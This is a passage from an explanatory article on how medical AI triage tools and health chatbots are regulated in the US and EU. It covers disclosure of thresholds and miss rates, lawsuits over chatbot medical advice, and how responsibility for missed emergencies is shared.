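Since May 2025, a US rule against discrimination in health care has required hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule sets no limit on how far miss rates may differ between groups. A service that uses separate thresholds for different groups needs to be able to justify them medically, but a service with one threshold and a known gap in miss rates may also have to explain how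 it responded.

### Consumer chatbots

Regulation in Europe and the US depends heavily on what the developer says its product is for. A company that sells an app to tell people whether they need an ambulance is making a medical claim, so its software will usually count as a medical device in Europe. In the US, the app can't use the exemption for software that advises clinicians, because its users are patients. A general chatbot answers the same question, but its developer has not presented it as a triage tool.

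OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally, but it isn't conclusive, because regulators can also consider how a company advertises a product. In Europe, a general chatbot falls under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright, and don't require the developer to measure how often the chatbot misses a medical emergency. As a result, a specialist app with a few thousand users can face stricter testing than a chatbot that millions of people consult about their health.

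Courts may impose some of the accountability that device rules do not. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI falsely presented it as safe. To decide these claims, a court would have to judge particular answers and OpenAI's public statements. Without a measured miss rate, neither side can readily show whether a dangerous answer was a rare failure or a predictable result of the chatbot's operating point.

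### What companies have to publish

None of these rules requires a hospital, telehealth service or chatbot company to publish the threshold it uses or the share of emergencies it misses. Some require part of the information:

- The AI Act will require providers of the listed high-risk systems to register them in a public EU database and include the instructions for use, which have to state accuracy.
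- The FDA publishes summaries of cleared devices, which usually include sensitivity and specificity from the developer's tests.
- Since January 2025, certified US health records systems have had to let their users see information about the predictive models supplied with them, including any validation and fairness results. The government proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025.

These documents describe tests done before or around the time of sale. If a hospital later changes the threshold, or its patients differ from those in the test, the published figures no longer describe the system's performance there. Patients have no general right to know how many emergencies a local triage system misses, and the service may not have measured it.

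Published figures could mislead if services counted different things. A service could raise its reported recall by using a looser definition of an emergency or reviewing fewer unflagged cases. A useful disclosure would therefore give the definition, the threshold, recall with its range, the false-positive rate, the date of the test and the number of emergencies in it.

### Who is responsible for a missed emergency

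The developer, the organisation that runs the system and the clinician who acts on its output can share responsibility for a missed emergency. The developer may have supplied a poor threshold or hidden its limits, the organisation may have failed to check the threshold locally, and the clinician may have ignored obvious symptoms because the software raised no alert. How a court divides responsibility depends on the country and the facts.

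The Singapore doctors accepted the X-ray software largely because a radiologist still reads every film. One told Kuang and colleagues that otherwise "100 percent of the responsibility" would fall on the family doctor, which seemed unfair. Another doubted that using a tool still on trial would help a doctor's defence if something went wrong. Individual doctors did not choose the threshold of 0.10 and could not have measured its miss rate themselves, so holding only them responsible would give nobody else a reason to check it.

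A service can avoid much of this confusion by naming one senior person who approves the threshold, reviews the monitoring results and has the authority to change the threshold or switch the system off. The vendor contract should give that person access to the scores, advance notice of model updates and the test results for each permitted setting. Without the scores, the service can count its errors but can't work out how another threshold would have performed.
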